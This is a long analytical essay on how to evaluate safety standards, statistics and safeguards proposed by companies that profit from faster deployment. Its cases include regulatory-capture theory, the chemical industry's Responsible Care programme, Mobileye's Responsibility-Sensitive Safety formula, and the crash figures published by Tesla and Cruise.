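# Safety proposals from companies that profit from faster deployment

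## Why companies propose safety rules, and how to tell whether the rules worked

Driverless cars, drones, medicines and AI systems can all hurt people, and the companies that want to sell them also do much of the thinking about their safety. They draft standards, publish accident figures, run safeguards and negotiate with regulators over how approval should work. An industry safety proposal is any standard, rule, safeguard, policy or body of safety evidence that these companies originate or negotiate. The companies are deploying firms, meaning they earn more when their product comes into use sooner or more widely. Their proposals may be sound, but outsiders need a way to judge them other than taking the firm's word or assuming the worst.

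The proposals come in five forms:

- A technical standard states a requirement that anyone can measure, such as the formula from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, for how much distance an automated car should keep.
- Published safety statistics set the product's record beside a benchmark rate, for instance the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets. Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have all released figures of this kind.
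- A company-run safeguard is a control that the firm operates itself: a drone maker's software that keeps aircraft away from airports, or a drug maker's checks on who may prescribe a dangerous medicine.
- A negotiated approval procedure changes how the regulator works. US drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency accepts deadlines for its reviews.
- A self-imposed policy is a promise about the firm's own conduct. AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do on finding them, belong here.

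### Why a firm would ask for rules

The most obvious reason companies propose safety rules is market access. If the law keeps a product off the market until someone shows that it is safe, and nobody has agreed on how to show that, the company can't sell it. The company can try to solve this by proposing a test.

Firms also prefer one rule to fifty. The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), traces this preference to the London weavers of the thirteenth century, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London dimensions. A single standard spares everyone the cost of making several versions, but the London weavers presumably gained more than the others, who had to change what they made.

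Some industries write rules because the public does not trust them. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, observed that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only where citizens and government see the industry as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry is the standard example. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, the American chemical makers' association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and plant safety, and made it compulsory for members. Until 2002 the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for members who ignored it.

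Responsible Care also illustrates a less flattering motive, which is to forestall stricter law. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that one critic, Givel, concluded from previously confidential association documents that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Even this motive can do some good. The paper also cites a theoretical model in which some firms free-ride, but enough others cut their pollution because they would face something costlier if the voluntary programme collapsed.

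A rule that costs a firm money can still benefit it if it costs a competitor more. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman says that large companies can bear the FDA's demand for proof that drugs are safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and that the costs of the Dodd-Frank bank reforms of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. Both rules may well be worth having. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises the same concern about digital platforms and AI tools, where incumbents that call for regulation can "convert public fears into private moats".

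Some of the people involved are also sincerely worried. Staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, were concerned as early as 2017 about children lying about their age to use virtual-reality products, according to leaked documents that Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). A company may not act on such worries. One proposal can serve all of these motives at once, and outsiders rarely learn which of them led to the decision, so motive is a poor basis for judging a proposal.

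### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulated firms shape the rules to benefit themselves. The classic account, the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". An industry can want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, curbs on substitute products (or help for complementary ones), and fixed prices. Cash draws in new firms that take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps them out. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

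Stigler thought voters put up with this mostly because they paid little attention to it. By his figures, quotas on imported oil made Americans pay $5 billion or more extra a year for petroleum products. But each consumer lost only a little, and would have had to study oil quotas and dozens of other policies to object. The oil companies already knew the subject thoroughly and could reward or punish a legislator with money and votes.

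Stigler's best evidence concerns truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every US state had them, which was a reasonable way to protect the roads. But Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and so competed with trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and didn't compete. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where trucks took less of the railroads' business because the average rail haul was long.

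The last of these findings has an innocent explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that sparsely populated states would have longer rail hauls and fewer people at risk from heavy trucks, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have chosen the same limits. They add that Stigler assumed, but did not show, that the industry's interest conflicted with the public's. His theory also fitted badly with the consumer and environmental laws that passed despite industry opposition, and with the deregulation of American airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article.

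Yandle's version allows for both interests. Laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays have the support of Baptists, who disapprove of drink, and bootleggers, who sell it illegally and make more money when legal sellers are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law. Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, when he found that industry representatives were occasionally afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. The theory explains why a law passes. It doesn't address whether Sunday closing reduces drunkenness, and the bootleggers' support isn't evidence either way.

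Researchers have so far documented how AI companies influence policy better than they have documented the results. In 15 of the 17 expert interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the expert named agenda-setting as a route for industry influence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined another channel, the public comments that anyone may file on proposed US rules. Across 2,664 comments on AI, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. They also found little sign that comments alone let firms dominate regulators with information. They repeat a caution from earlier work on regulatory capture that a rule matching what an industry wanted does not, by itself, prove that the industry captured the regulator. Plenty of AI lobbying opposes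 rules altogether. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary of research from 2026, the dominant industry narratives are that "regulation stifles innovation" and that red tape does the same.

### What firms know and what they can lose

One reasonable reply to the regulatory capture argument is that firms know their products best. Clark and Hadfield (2020) argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments move much more slowly than AI and have limited money for keeping up with it. Clark worked at OpenAI, so the claim comes from an interested party, though it is not implausible. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are far more suspicious of industry, agree that a company is close to its product, holds the data and is often the first to notice a harm, but they object that it may then keep quiet. Asbestos companies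 were among the first to see what the fibres did to their workers' lungs, and Exxon had accurate projections of global warming from the late 1970s. These companies had no remedy that would preserve their profits, and they did not disclose what they had found.

The other reply is that a firm can lose its market after an accident. Uber suspended all its self-driving cars after a crash in 2018. General Motors closed its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, in December 2024, fourteen months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Bloomberg recounts that accident in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

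A company's safety failure can also hurt its rivals, as *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) documents. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% as a group, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the industry's new safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". This gives careful firms a strong reason to want rules that bind careless ones.

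However, this is a weaker guarantee of safety than it looks. If rivals bear some of the losses from an accident, the firm that causes it doesn't bear them all. The industry also needs to protect its reputation, which is slightly different from its safety. Barnett and King found that accidents at one US chemical firm did less damage to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. They also note that earlier researchers had found that several important institutions of this kind benefited firms, but had found no evidence that they reduced harmful behaviour.

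### Speed and harm

A proposal therefore needs separate ratings for speed and harm. The speed rating measures whether the proposal got the product into use sooner or more widely, either by hastening approval or by preventing a stricter rule. The harm rating measures whether deaths and injuries fell after adjusting for exposure, which is the amount of use, such as miles driven, flights made or patients treated. Without this adjustment, a company could look dangerous merely because it had grown.

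| | Harm fell | Harm did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Faster or wider use | Firm and public both gain | Firm gains; public gets no added protection |
| No faster or wider use | Public gains; firm gets no easier access | Neither gains |

Stigler's theory mainly explains the top right of the table, where a firm profits from a rule that doesn't work. It explains little about the top left, where the firm profits and the rule works. In the bottom row, a firm may run an effective safeguard for years and get no easier treatment from the regulator, which discourages other firms from doing the same.

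### What would have happened otherwise

It is hard to tell whether a proposed safety rule worked without estimating what would have happened if nobody had proposed it. The alternative might have been a stricter rule, the same rule some years later, or no rule. For example, a voluntary code that cuts accidents by a tenth is better than no rule, but it leaves people worse off if it took the place of a law that would have halved accidents.

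*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership in Responsible Care raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. A simple comparison suggests the opposite, because between 1990 and 2000 toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants. But firms chose whether to join, and those that did may have been cleaning up anyway. To account for this, the study used an instrumental variable, which here means a reason to join that had nothing to do with the plant being measured. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join the programme, and joining would also bring in its Louisiana plant, even though nothing in Louisiana has changed.

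The same pair found nearly the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants. The programme therefore seems to have made pollution worse and accidents rarer, so whether it "reduced harm" depends on which harm is meant. Neither study can show what law Congress might have passed if the industry had had no programme to point to, because members and non-members were subject to the same federal statutes.

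### The cost of delay

People can die while they wait for a product that would have saved them, so the stricter or slower alternative isn't always the safer one. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled this choice for driverless cars. In their model, if Americans could buy cars 10% safer than the average human driver from 2020, and those cars improved with use, the cars would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators held out for nearly perfect cars, arriving in 2040, the cars would save 580,000 lives by the same year, 2070.

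The result depends on the first cars being 10% safer, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to check this. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. She thought the right time to deploy was probably between the two scenarios. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said that neither he nor the firm had influenced the work.

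Drugs raise the same problem. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the faster reviews that followed when companies began paying fees saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper bound for the loss was about 56,000 life-years. The gain is an economic benefit converted into years of life, and the loss covers only drugs that later left the market for safety reasons, so neither number is a count of patients.

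Firms that deploy a product naturally like this argument. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on Schneier on Security, comments that a neurosurgeon's op-ed in favour of driverless cars "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo". The neurosurgeon could still be right, depending on how often the product turns out to be bad.

Suppose that approving a product a year earlier saves a net 80 lives if the product is good and loses 500 if it is bad, and the regulator cannot tell in advance which it is. If 10% of such products are bad, the expected result of early approval is 0.90 × 80 − 0.10 × 500 = 22 lives saved. If 15% are bad, it is 0.85 × 80 − 0.15 × 500 = −7, or seven lives lost. The break-even point is 80 ÷ 580, about 13.8%. A difference of a few percentage points therefore determines whether early approval saves or loses lives, and a fairly mild sponsorship effect (the bias in studies that an interested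 party has paid for) could hide that difference.

If the firm proposes a safety test that takes no extra time and permanently stops half of the bad products, the share of all products that are bad and still get through falls from 15% to 7.5%. Early approval then saves 0.85 × 80 − 0.075 × 500 = 30.5 lives per product on average. The firm gets its extra year of sales, and the public is better off too. If the test catches nothing but still reassures the regulator enough to approve a year early, the firm gets the same extra year, but each approval causes a net loss of seven lives on average.

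## Mobileye's safe-distance formula for automated cars

In 2017 Mobileye, then a subsidiary of the chip maker Intel, proposed a mathematical definition of careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, offered it because they considered it impractical to prove a car's safety by test driving. By their figures, a human driver has a fatal accident about once in a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. They expected the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, which would take some 30 billion test miles to show. Any change to the car's planning software would require the company to repeat the test. Even that distance would prove little, since a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of driving a billion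 hours without one.

Mobileye's alternative was to prove that the car's decisions are safe, in the way that one proves a theorem.

### The rules, and what "responsible" means

RSS turns five rules of ordinary driving into mathematics:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way when another driver fails to give it.
- Take care where you can't see far.
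- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another one.

The rules are an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, whereas RSS sets in advance the worst behavior a driver should expect from others, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

RSS defines a safe lengthwise distance and a safe sideways distance between any two cars. When both distances are too short, the situation is dangerous and each car must make a "proper response", such as braking at a set rate or stopping its drift towards the other. If the cars then collide, the one that failed to respond properly is responsible.

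The claim that a compliant car never causes a crash therefore means only that the car will never be the one that broke the rules. It can still be in a crash, and on a busy motorway it cannot stop other cars from driving into it. There would be no crashes at all only if every road user complied.

Some critics suspected that RSS was meant to protect manufacturers from liability. Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2017), called that a misunderstanding in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*. Under RSS, a car with a green light is still at fault if it hits a vehicle blocking the junction, and it may cross a solid line to escape a collision. Shashua also said that Mobileye had examined 37 types of crash, covering 99.4% of the 6 million crashes in a US government study, and found none where RSS assigned blame contrary to common sense. Mobileye was checking its own work, and the result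 shows at most that RSS blames the right driver, not that it prevents crashes.

### The following distance

The best-known part of RSS is the gap that a car must leave behind another one in its lane. The formula uses these quantities:

- d is the minimum gap between the cars.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
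- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

A car that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v travels v²/(2·b) before it stops. If the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, it covers v_f²/(2·b_max). The rear car takes a moment to react, and in the worst case it is speeding up at the time. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² before braking, by which point its speed is v_r + ρ·a, and it needs a further (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' totals:

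d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max), or zero if this is negative.

The derivation compares only the cars' final positions. That is enough if the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, because once their speeds match, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. Under that condition, a car that starts at a safe distance and brakes whenever the distance becomes unsafe never reaches the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for the lengthwise rules with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof.

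So the mathematics is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the numbers that go into it. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap is 22 metres. Other assumptions about the front car widen the range:

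| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 13.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 27.0 m |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 47.0 m |

At this speed, 40 metres matches the two-second rule, while 22 metres is a gap of just over one second. Each distance is provably safe under its own assumptions. But if a car keeps 22 metres because its software is set for braking at 6 m/s², and it manages only 4 m/s² on a wet day, it will hit the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

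Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than expected, and that assuming no limit on its braking would make normal traffic impossible. They therefore wanted regulators to set the values. This matters because a manufacturer that chose its own values could use the same formula to justify a gap of 14 metres or one of 65 metres.

### What Mobileye stood to gain

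Mobileye needed an agreed safety test before it could sell driverless cars in large numbers, and the 2017 paper describes an accepted safety model as "a necessary condition for the success of autonomous vehicles". The test also had to be affordable. The paper claims that Mobileye's full design could meet the thousandfold target with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving data, while the statistical approach would take a billion hours on the road. Shashua warned that without a model, companies would compete over who had more sensors or test miles, and the cars would become too expensive. Any company with fewer test miles than its rivals would also benefit if regulators stopped counting them.

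Mobileye's test fleet already ran RSS, so complying with a rule based on it would have cost Mobileye less than its competitors, much as the London cloth standard suited London's weavers. But Mobileye published the model for anyone to use, and the Chinese company Baidu demonstrated an open-source version in 2019.

Jack Weast, the Intel and Mobileye executive who led the effort to turn RSS into a standard, said in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that automated cars "would never ship" if perfection were the only acceptable level of safety. The claim serves his companies' commercial interests, but it is also true, because perfect safety would mean driving at walking pace or not at all.

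### From Mobileye's model to an industry standard

RSS received its first big endorsement from other companies in 2019, when Intel and ten others, including BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, published a white paper called *Safety First for Automated Driving*. The paper included RSS in its discussion of how a car plans its movements. According to Mobileye, the International Organization for Standardization then adopted the paper as a technical report, a possible first step towards a standard.

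The more important effort was IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE. Weast chaired the working group. As the work began, Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that the group would start from RSS and produce a rules-based mathematical model. The standard published in 2022 is more modest. It lists what an automated car's safety model must consider about other road users in common situations, and lets the company choose the model.

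The standard doesn't set any values either. When one car follows another, it assumes that the leader will brake no harder than a maximum, which it represents with a symbol instead of a number. According to the working group's slides, IEEE (2022), the standard also sets no pass or fail criteria for any scenario. The working group found only two relevant numbers in existing regulation. A United Nations rule treats braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule allows the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

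In *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, an interview published by IEEE's standards arm (IEEE SA), Weast compared the missing values to speed limits, which governments also have to choose. This is consistent with what Mobileye said in 2017. His promise that consumers could "trust that AV safety is consistent across brands and regions" is harder to defend. Two companies can both follow IEEE 2846 and leave very different gaps between vehicles. According to the working group's own page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not guarantee overall safety and excludes perception errors. The group's later guide to choosing values carries a similar disclaimer.

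By then Mobileye no longer had much control over the standard. About 30 organisations, including Waymo, Uber and Nvidia, had one vote each, and when Weast stepped down in 2022, Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair. Companies with their own safety models had little reason to vote for Mobileye's formula, which may be why the standard kept the assumptions but dropped the equation.

Regulators showed interest in RSS but seem to have made limited use of it. The IEEE group presented its standard to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the US road safety regulator and Chinese officials. Mobileye reported that a Chinese standards body had approved a proposal to base a safety standard on RSS, and that an Arizona research institute was using RSS to develop safety measures, but neither amounts to approving a car.

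### The European comparison

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. It covered cars that keep their lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. It used simple models of what a driver could manage to decide which crashes such a car must avoid. If the modelled driver avoids a crash, the automated car must avoid it too. When the UN set out to amend the regulation, RSS was one of the candidates for a new model.

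The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) also had a candidate model. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared RSS with the JRC's model and the two already in the regulation. They used 99 severe cut-ins, in which one car moved into another's lane at close range, from drone recordings of German motorways. The human drivers had avoided a crash every time, so a good model should too.

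RSS and the JRC's model avoided all 99 crashes. The regulation's "competent and careful" driver model crashed in 9 cases and its other model in 14, although the real drivers in those cases never needed to brake harder than 3 m/s². The regulation's models react only in an emergency, whereas RSS and the JRC's model account for stopping distances and react earlier. On this test, the company's proposal was stricter than the rule in force because fewer crashes counted as unavoidable under it.

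The next test was for needless braking. In 243,897 pairs of cars travelling in neighbouring lanes, where nobody cut in, RSS braked 786 times and the JRC's model 15,782 times. But the JRC's model mostly slowed gently, as human drivers do. RSS either brakes hard or does nothing, and in one case it slowed the car by 25 m/s. Sudden braking on a motorway for no visible reason could endanger the cars behind.

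RSS did worst in a set of artificial cut-ins where the other car drifted slowly across while the RSS car approached much faster. A car that held its speed would have got past, but the RSS car braked and the two collided. By RSS's own definitions the drifting car would presumably be responsible, so the result doesn't contradict Mobileye's claim, but the passengers would still be in a crash. The result may partly reflect how the JRC programmed the model. In the 2017 paper, an evasive manoeuvre counts only if it would avoid a collision with a car that carries on as before, while the JRC's version had to brake whenever steering straight did not restore a safe distance.

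RSS also failed to prevent crashes in a few high-speed tests where the car in front braked much harder than the 6 m/s² that the JRC had allowed for. Mattas and colleagues note that more cautious values would have prevented these crashes.

The JRC doesn't sell cars, but it was comparing its own model with a competitor's, and it had chosen the values for both. The recordings contained no crashes, and the researchers acknowledged that the sample was small. The JRC's model went into the amended regulation.

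### Ice, hills and better brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) describe *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* as part of a project to validate RSS externally. That overstates its independence, since Weast worked at Intel and Intel paid for the research. Still, they found real problems with the sponsor's model, and these findings are easier to believe than praise would have been.

One problem with the formula is that it compares only where the cars stop, so it can miss a collision while both are still moving if the rear car has better brakes. In the worked example, if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But because the rear car reacts half a second late, it needs a gap of almost two metres to avoid touching the car ahead. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the rear car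 brakes less hard, and Koopman and colleagues supplied an extra equation to cover it.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows the true braking values at a given moment. Tyre grip limits braking, and grip depends on the tyres, the surface and the weather. Turning uses some of that grip, and on a downhill road gravity works against the brakes. If μ is the coefficient of friction, g is gravity and θ is the angle of the slope, a car's maximum deceleration is g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ). With μ at 0.1, roughly a sheet of ice, that is about 1 m/s² on a flat road and half that on a 5% downhill slope. On a 10% downhill slope the car cannot slow down, so no following distance is safe.

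For two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the paper gives gaps ranging from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car has poor grip, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface. A car that always kept the 727-metre gap would be useless in good weather.

Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and to prove a safe distance for each. The car then has to work out which category it is in. The proofs still hold, but the uncertainty now lies in the choice of category, where a mistake could be just as deadly. Later researchers have tried to adjust the formula more directly. *VLM-CASE* (2026) ties the assumed braking to the condition of the road surface and adds distance when visibility is poor.

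RSS also assumes that the car knows what is around it. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, RSS cannot stop a car from hitting a vehicle that its sensors have missed. Mobileye's 2017 paper proposes using at least two independent systems capable of detecting each object. This is reasonable engineering, but it means that much of the evidence for safety must again come from testing.

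### Effects on approval and crashes

None of these studies links RSS to fewer real crashes or to earlier approval. The evidence for RSS consists of proofs and simulations. Shashua presented the thousandfold improvement in safety as a belief. Checking it would require crash rates for similar cars with and without RSS on the same roads. The overall crash rates that robotaxi companies publish don't allow that comparison.

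As for the speed of deployment, the UN adopted its first approval rule without RSS and chose a different model when it amended the rule. IEEE 2846 may have made it easier for companies and regulators to discuss safety in the same terms, but a regulator using it must still decide how hard the car in front might brake.

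## Crash statistics published by Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

Mobileye hoped a formula could replace crash statistics. Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have instead relied on those statistics, and all three have announced that their cars crash much less often than human drivers do. To check such a claim, an outsider needs the crash count, the mileage and a fair benchmark rate, but the company holds the crash and mileage data and often chooses the benchmark.

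Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver-assistance systems. This rule, the Standing General Order, does not require them to report mileage, so anyone calculating a crash rate must get the mileage from another source, usually the company.

### Autosteer and the missing miles

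In January 2017 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, begun after a fatal crash in Florida. According to the closing report, the cars' crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the Autopilot feature that keeps a car in its lane. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the figure the same day. NHTSA had calculated it from Tesla's data and did not publish the crash counts or the mileage.

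Those numbers became public only because a research firm in Maryland sued for them. According to Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), NHTSA refused to release the data because it thought disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government relented in November 2018, 641 days after the firm's request.

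Before Autosteer, the Tesla cars had 86 crashes with airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles, or 1.33 per million miles. Afterwards they had 192 in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million, a fall of 39%.

The problem is in the mileage data. NHTSA had asked Tesla for the mileage at which each car received Autosteer. Tesla apparently supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it, and for most cars at least one reading was missing or the two didn't match. NHTSA left out the miles it couldn't assign to the period before or after installation, but it still counted the airbag deployments.

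| Tesla's mileage records | Cars | Airbag deployments before | Miles counted before | Airbag deployments after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| A gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
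| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

NHTSA therefore counted 18 airbag deployments before Autosteer in cars for which it counted no earlier miles. For the 8,881 cars with a gap between readings, it ignored nearly 59 million miles, 2.6 times the mileage it counted for those cars before Autosteer. Both mistakes inflate the earlier crash rate. A rough correction is to drop the 18 deployments and split the missing miles equally between the two periods. This gives a rate of about 0.72 per million miles both before and after Autosteer, which eliminates the 40% fall.

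In the 5,714 cars with complete records, the airbag deployment rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles after Autosteer was installed, an increase of 59%. This does not show that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous, because these cars are only 13% of the total and may differ from the rest. Quality Control Systems Corp. said it could not vouch for Tesla's data. In its statistical model, cars that had covered more miles were less likely to have had an airbag deployment, an odd result that time off the road for repairs might explain. The data also leave out cars scrapped before Autosteer arrived, and they cover all driving with Autosteer installed, whether or not the driver was using it.

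A more natural comparison would have been with Teslas of the same age that never had Autopilot, but NHTSA didn't ask for data on those. In insurance records, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

The Maryland firm had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors and paid for the work itself. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory", but the 40% figure had been circulating for more than a year.

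### Tesla's Full Self-Driving figures

Tesla has made larger claims for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that still requires the driver to supervise it. After the company launched its robotaxi service in Austin, its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged these figures in a letter to NHTSA, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June. The senators relied largely on a Reuters investigation.

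Critics' most serious objection is that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. It compared airbag deployments in its own fleet with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which are more common and often milder. If tow-away crashes were twice as common as airbag crashes, a car of average safety would seem to crash half as often as the average. Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments instead.

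Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features. It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window. If FSD steers towards a hazard and the driver takes over ten seconds before the crash, Tesla counts it as a crash without FSD. Because the cars report their own crashes over a mobile connection, a crash that destroys the reporting equipment may be missing from Tesla's data.

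Tesla says that FSD, supervised by an attentive driver, is several times safer than manual driving. Musk's chart used a revised method. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor coverage or damaged equipment can affect the data, and it tells drivers that FSD does not make the car autonomous.

The senators' criticisms make it likely that Tesla's figures exaggerate the benefit of FSD, but they don't establish that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The senators had no better estimate. Tesla routinely withholds details of its FSD crash reports as confidential business information, and NHTSA has let it do so. Even a perfectly accurate crash rate for FSD would measure the software and a human driver working together, and would be little guide to how the software performs without a driver.

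### Cruise's benchmark and the San Francisco crash

In 2023 Cruise announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over a million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco. That September it raised the figure to 65% in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023). It also claimed 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

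The new figures used a benchmark from a study of 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) led the study, with support from Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The study was worth doing because, as UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* explains, police reports leave out minor crashes, and national mileage data don't distinguish city streets from motorways.

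Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* set its benchmark at 64.9 crashes per million miles, higher than the rate observed in either of the two fleets it studied. The larger fleet had 36.2 crashes per million miles, and the smaller one, which had better instruments, had 50.5. The paper attributes the increase to a statistical model, developed by Cruise, that corrected for missed crashes. The correction is reasonable in principle, because if two detectors monitor the same cars and each records crashes that the other misses, both have probably missed some more. But it works only if the researchers can tell when two records describe the same crash.

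In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) suspected that the researchers had counted some crashes twice in the benchmark. They also noted that the researchers had a crash rate they were confident in for a small part of the city, but used a higher rate for the whole city. Double counting and the higher rate would both have made Cruise look better.

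Cruise made further choices in its own favour. Its claimed rate, 65% below the benchmark, is about 23 collisions per million miles, but it had listed 36 in its first million. Cruise had said it would adjust for its cars detecting collisions that the human study could not, which presumably accounts for the other 13. For the 94% claim, it assumed that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of their crashes, and it decided itself which of its own crashes were its fault.

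Chen and Shladover made a separate comparison using reports that companies had filed with regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits to test and deploy automated cars, paid for the comparison.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
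| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
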